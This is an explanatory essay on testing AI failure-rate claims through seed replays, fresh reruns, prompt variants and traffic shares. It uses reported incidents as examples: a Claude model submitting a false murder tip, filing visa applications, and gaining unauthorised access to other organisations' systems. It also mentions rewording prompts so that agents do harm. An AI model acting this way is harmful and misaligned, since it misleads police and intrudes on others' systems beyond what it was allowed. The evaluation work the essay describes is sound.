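On 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5, a small language model made by Anthropic, submitted a false tip about an unsolved murder to the Philadelphia police. Anthropic disclosed this on 9 October in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), along with other cases in which its models did things they shouldn't have on real websites. According to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the model's task was to invent and perform example tasks on randomly selected web pages. The tip was marked as spam and never reached the police, who later found it in the website's records.

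Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that the instructions prohibited the model from logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying anything or submitting anything destructive, but didn't rule out submitting forms. The model wrote that it remembered seeing someone who matched the description near the street named on the page, although the page didn't contain a description. It left the name and contact fields blank and submitted the form.

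To apply the table, we can count each complete run of the test as one use and treat the instructions and web page together as the prompt. Someone might claim that this set-up sends the police false information at most once per million runs.

The finite frequency depends on the number of runs, which neither news report gives. If there were 20,000, the rate is 50 per million. Anthropic has turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it confirms that its monitoring works, so this test's tally is final for now. If the test had fewer than a million runs, the tip refutes the claim about finite frequency. There may have been more than one false tip. Anthropic took 72 days to find this one and describes its cases as those it has identified to date.

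The tip places no constraint on the limiting frequency. Under the long-run propensity reading, the chance of at least one false tip in 20,000 runs would be only 2.0% at the claimed rate, so the 5% rule would reject the claim. But the rule is fair only if someone decided to count false police tips before one occurred. Anthropic was looking for many kinds of unintended action. If there are 100 such kinds and each happens independently once per million runs, there is an 86% chance of seeing at least one in 20,000 runs. An engineer who then tested only the kind that had occurred would reject a true claim.

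On a single-case reading, the failure shows that the model had some tendency to send a false tip from that page under those instructions. If we treat the model as a function of prompt and seed, it would send the same tip again given an exact copy of the page and the same random draws.

We can probably learn more from the tip about this kind of page than about the average failure rate. The test selected its pages at random, which suits the formula for the expected p(x). Most web pages have no form for murder tips, so p(x) is practically zero for them. Suppose one page in 100,000 has such a form, and the model sends a false tip in 10% of runs on each of these pages. The average failure rate is then one in a million, but the expected p(x) for the page where the model failed is 10%, and it would still be 10% if such forms were a thousand times rarer.

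This page plausibly had a high p(x). The test asked the model to perform an example task, and filling in the form is an obvious task for a page that has one. Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic thinks the model was only producing example content and wasn't trying to mislead anyone. An engineer should therefore expect other pages with such forms to be risky under the same instructions.

IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's AI Model Triggers White House Crackdown After Filing 20 Visas* (2026) reports that an Anthropic model submitted 20 US visa applications during testing. If 20 separate runs each submitted one, the failure rate on that task was almost certainly far above one in a million, because at that rate 20 failures would take about 20 million runs on average. If one run submitted all 20, they count as a single failure with 20 consequences.

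*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) reports more serious incidents, in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. Anthropic first found three among roughly 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests, a rate of one in 47,000. After discovering a fourth in transcripts that the first search had missed, it scanned about 481 million transcripts of many kinds. It found the same four incidents and no others as severe, a rate of one in 120 million.

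These two rates differ by a factor of about 2,600, mostly because of what Anthropic counted as a use. All four incidents happened in tests built by the same outside partner. The model had been told it was in a simulation without internet access, but it was connected to the internet by mistake. The lower rate therefore depends heavily on how few of the 481 million transcripts came from tests like these. Neither rate applies to the false tip, because Anthropic considers the tip much less severe than the incidents it was counting.

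## Rerunning the failing case and restating the claim

Unless the company has already retired the model, one failure in 400,000 uses doesn't settle whether it fails more than once per million uses. But the failure does give an engineer a prompt to investigate, in four steps:

1. Replay the same prompt with the same seed.
2. Run the same prompt many times with fresh seeds.
3. Run close variants of the prompt.
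4. Estimate what share of traffic the prompt and its variants make up.

Suppose the failure resembled Ana's. A customer asked for a command to delete a folder called "old project", and the model left out the quotation marks around the name. The computer read it as two names, so the command deleted a folder called "project" that the customer wanted to keep.

### The same prompt and seed

If the replay produces the same bad answer, the engineer knows that the customer's report was genuine and that the company's records are complete enough to reproduce the failure. The engineer can then find the token where the answer went wrong. But we learn nothing more about p(x), because every replay repeats the same use, so even a hundred successful replays count as one failure.

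Even if the replay produces a good answer, the original failure still happened. Something other than the prompt and seed has probably changed, such as the weights, the hidden instructions or the batch of other customers' requests on the server. Exact replay is possible if the company controls all of these. *EigenAI* (2026) describes a test in which two servers with the same type of chip processed 1,000 prompts, and all 10,000 runs matched exactly. On a different type of chip, the logits differed by about 0.0000001. When the model samples, a difference this small changes a token only if the random draw lands almost exactly on the border between two tokens. vLLM's *Reproducibility*, a help page for a program that many companies use to run models, guarantees identical results only with special settings and on the same hardware and vLLM version.

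Customers have less control. OpenAI's *Advanced usage* says that repeating a seed gives "(mostly) deterministic" answers. Each answer comes with a system fingerprint, which OpenAI's *Reproducible outputs with the seed parameter* describes as a code for the current combination of weights, infrastructure and other settings. If the fingerprint has changed, the replay may not be a fair one. Microsoft's *Reproducible output* says that answers still vary fairly often even when the seed and fingerprint both match, especially if they are long. Some customers may be unable to set a seed. In a forum thread, *Is the seed parameter getting deprecated?*, a user complains that OpenAI's newer interface has no such setting.

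If nobody recorded the seed, an engineer with the weights and the full answer may be able to recover it. One pass through the model gives the token probabilities at every step of the recorded answer. The engineer can then generate the random draws for each possible seed and check which seed produces the recorded tokens. Checking all 4.3 billion 32-bit seeds is practical, but checking every 64-bit seed would take almost 600 years at a billion seeds per second.

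An agent's failure is harder to replay because fixing the seed doesn't keep a web page or a database from changing. Hydari and Iqbal recommend logging everything the model received, every tool call and its result, and every retry. The engineer can then give the model the recorded results instead of calling the live tools again.

### The same prompt with fresh seeds

Reruns with fresh seeds measure p(x). Here is what 1,000 of them should show if the failing prompt came from Model A, B or C:

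| Model | p(x) for the failing prompt | Expected failures in 1,000 reruns | Chance of at least one | Average estimate of p(x) if the original failure is included |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 in a million | 0.001 | 0.1% | 1 in 1,000 |
| B | 1 | 1,000 | 100% | 1 |
| C | 1 in 1,000 | 1 | 63% | 2 in 1,000 |

A single good answer would exclude Model B, because Model B always fails on its bad prompts. But zero failures in 1,000 reruns would hardly separate A from C. That result has a 99.9% chance with Model A and a 37% chance with Model C, so it is only 2.7 times as likely with A. An engineer who had thought the two equally likely should now put A at 73%. Zero failures in 5,000 reruns would be about 150 times as likely with A. A failure would be much stronger evidence, because at least one failure in 1,000 reruns is about 630 times as likely with Model C as with Model A.

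Without assuming that the model is one of these three, the engineer can conclude from 1,000 good answers only that p(x) is below about three in 1,000, with 95% confidence. That bound is 3,000 times the claimed average rate. To measure a much smaller p(x), the engineer would need far more reruns or a method such as importance sampling.

The last column shows why the engineer must leave the original failure out of the count. The engineer chose this prompt because it had failed, so including that failure guarantees at least one failure in 1,001 tries, however safe the prompt is. For Model A, the resulting estimate of p(x) would be about a thousand times too high. The original failure is still a good reason to suspect the prompt, since the expected p(x) of a prompt that has failed is at least as high as the average failure rate.

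The automated judge can cause a similar error. If it wrongly flags one good answer in 1,000, Model A will look like Model C. Someone should therefore read the flagged answers, which is easy when there are only a few.

Reruns are also worthless if they all use the same seed. By default, vLLM sets its seed to 0 whenever it starts, so a script that restarts it before each rerun could collect the same answer 1,000 times, even at a temperature of 1. Attaching the same seed to every request has the same effect. Rerunning the prompt in the customer's original chat is also a mistake, because the model would then receive its earlier answer along with the prompt. If the company has updated the model since the failure, the reruns measure the new model's p(x).

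Prompts often fail again after failing once. Of the 771 prompts on which Qwen 2.5 7B failed at least once in Broadwater and Broadwater's five tries, 764 also failed in the separate run of 150 tries. For a Gemma model, which failed much less often overall, 76 of 84 did. A risky prompt can also cause failures in other models. In *When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms*, Jones, Zhang and colleagues (2026) reworded harmless computer tasks until an agent did something harmful. The 117 successful rewordings that people checked also led a range of other agents to misbehave. Because the researchers were searching for prompts that cause harm, a failure that an ordinary customer encounters may be less repeatable.

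With an agent, the engineer also has to decide where to start the rerun. One of the models in Anthropic's cybersecurity incidents stopped its attack when it recognised the name of a real company. Anthropic reran the model from that point for up to ten actions at a time, and the model stopped its attack in only 5.5% of the reruns, so the original good outcome was probably lucky. But reruns from the middle of a task don't measure the failure probability of the whole task. If an agent gets into a dangerous situation in 1% of runs and then fails half the time, reruns from the start will fail 0.5% of the time and reruns from the dangerous situation will fail 50% of the time. Anthropic also warns that a model restarted in the middle may misbehave partly because it is continuing what it was already doing.

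### Close variants of the prompt

The customer's exact prompt may never occur again, particularly if it included a list of their files. The engineer can find out which other prompts share the fault by changing one detail at a time, such as the folder's name, the wording of the request or the language. Suppose the original prompt failed in all 1,000 reruns, and the model failed on every variant with a space in the folder's name and on none without one. The engineer can then treat all requests to delete a folder with a space in its name as one class.

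One good answer to one variant doesn't show that the fault is limited to the original wording, because small changes can make a large difference. When Anthropic replaced the real company's name with an invented one, the share of reruns in which the model stopped fell from 5.5% to zero. In another incident, Anthropic added a reminder of which systems the model was allowed to touch. The model stopped 90% of the time if the reminder was the last thing it had read, but only 40% if the reminder came three turns earlier.

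For prompts built from a template, Kim and colleagues automated the search for failures. Their program starts by choosing names and numbers at random, then increasingly favours values that appeared in failing prompts. It corrects for this bias with importance sampling when it estimates the average failure rate. In the best case, it reached the same precision as random choice with 1/156 as many runs.

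To estimate the average p(x) of the class, the engineer should draw variants in the proportions in which customers send them. Variants chosen because they fail would make the whole class look too risky unless the engineer corrects for how they were chosen. Running a thousand variants once each usually gives a better estimate than running ten variants 100 times each.

Each variant also needs its own seed. *Break Step* (2026) explains that in vLLM, requests with the same seed receive the same random numbers at each step, even if their prompts are unrelated. The same unlikely tokens then get a boost at the same positions in every answer. If one variant fails because of an unlucky draw, others could fail for the same reason, and the engineer might mistake one unlucky seed for a fault in the whole class.

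### The prompt's share of traffic

The average failure rate r is the sum of D(x)p(x) over all prompts, where D(x) is a prompt's share of traffic. None of the terms can be negative, so the sum is at least as large as any one of them:

$$r=\sum_x D(x)\,p(x)\;\ge\; D(x_0)\,p(x_0)$$

Here $x_0$ is the prompt that failed. The same bound holds for a class of prompts if we use the class's share of uses and its average p(x). If requests to delete a folder with a space in its name always fail and make up one in 100,000 uses, the average failure rate is at least ten per million, so the claim of at most one per million is false.

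| Prompts | Share of traffic | Average p(x) | Average failure rate is at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| Folders with a space in the name | 1 in 100,000 | 1 | 10 per million |
| One exact prompt | 1 in 50 million | 1 | 0.02 per million |
| One of Model C's risky prompts | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 0.01 per million |
| Greetings | 3 in 100 | 1 in 10,000 | 3 per million |

A prompt that always fails therefore doesn't refute the claim unless it is common enough. Model B has such prompts and still meets the claim, because together they make up only one in a million uses. A small p(x) can also refute the claim if the prompt is very common. Sheahan and Carroll report that 3% of their sample of public chatbot conversations consisted of a single greeting. At that share, a model that failed on one greeting in 30,000 would reach one failure per million uses from greetings alone.

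The company has to estimate the share from its log. Suppose the engineer searches the 400,000 logged uses and finds three more requests to delete a folder with a space in its name. The original request doesn't count here either, because it prompted the search. Three in 400,000 is 7.5 per million, with a 95% confidence interval from about 1.5 to 22 per million. The reruns and variants put p(x) close to 1, so even the low end of the interval gives an average failure rate above one per million. The reruns and the traffic data are together enough to reject the claim, although the single failure in 400,000 uses that prompted them was not.

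The engineer should also read the three logged answers. If they contain the same mistake, the model has failed at least four times in 400,000 uses, which would happen to Model A only about 0.08% of the time. If they are fine, the reruns differ from the real service in some way, and the engineer shouldn't use them to estimate p(x).

A small log may not show how common the class is. By the same arithmetic that Sheahan and Carroll use for failures, a class that never appears among 100,000 conversations could still make up about three in 100,000. If the search program wrongly includes one in 10,000 unrelated prompts, a class that makes up one in 100,000 uses will look 11 times as common as it is. The engineer should also leave out any copies of the prompt that the customer resent after the bad answer, and check that the log covers the same traffic as the claim.

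The bound can show that the failure rate is too high but not that it is low enough, because even if the class is very rare, the model may fail on many other prompts that nobody has investigated.

### Four testable claims

A company could replace "fails once per million uses" with one or more of the following claims. Each also needs a definition of failure, a model version and the sampling settings.

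| Type of claim | Example | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| A count over a period | The model will fail at most 65 times in its first 50 million uses in 2027 | A 66th failure in those uses |
| An average over stated traffic | On prompts drawn at random from March's traffic, the model fails at most once per million uses on average | 16 failures on 10 million freshly drawn prompts, or a class of prompts whose share times average p(x) is above one per million |
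| A ceiling on every prompt's p(x) | No prompt has a p(x) above one in a million | One prompt that fails too often in fresh-seed reruns |
| A share of failing seeds | On this prompt, at most 4,294 of the 4,294,967,296 possible 32-bit seeds lead to a failure | A list of 4,295 failing seeds |

The promised limit on failures is a claim about a finite frequency, so a complete log would show whether it held, without any statistics. The company should set the limit above the expected number of failures to allow for chance. Model A is expected to fail about 50 times in 50 million uses, so if the company promised at most 65 failures, it would break that promise about 2% of the time.

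Checking the average failure rate requires a statistical test. A model with a failure rate of exactly one per million uses has a 5% chance of failing 16 or more times on 10 million prompts, while a model with twice that rate has an 84% chance.

The ceiling is by far the strongest claim, and Model A is the only one of the three that meets it. Even one failure in 1,000 reruns would count against it, because a prompt at the ceiling has only a 0.1% chance of failing at least once in that many runs. But an engineer who tests 1,000 different prompts should expect about one such failure by luck, and should confirm it with a second set of reruns. No test can confirm the ceiling for every possible prompt. It is probably false for most current models, so a company may have to limit it to a stated list of prompts. At temperature zero or with a fixed seed, p(x) is either 0 or 1, so the ceiling means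 that the model never fails.

Running all 4.3 billion seeds on a server where batches don't affect the answers would give the exact share that fail. At 1,800 tokens per try and 50 cents per million tokens, this would cost about $3.9 million for one prompt. A random sample of seeds would be much cheaper but would give only an estimate. The share is the customer's failure probability only if the server is equally likely to pick every seed.

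An operator, a company that runs the model for many customers, needs the count to budget for compensation and the average to predict how a similar month will go. Neither is much use to a single user who sends the same few prompts every day. Model B's average can be accurate even if one such user gets a bad answer every time. That user needs a ceiling that covers their own prompts, or the share of failing seeds for each prompt.

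The target of an attack needs the ceiling to hold for every prompt, because the attacker will look for the worst prompt, however rare it is in ordinary traffic. The service must also limit the number of tries. At a p(x) of one in a million, an attacker who tries 1,000 times a day has a 31% chance of causing at least one failure within a year. If the service also lets customers choose the seed, an attacker who finds one failing seed can keep reusing it, so the target would need a guarantee that no seed fails on any prompt.
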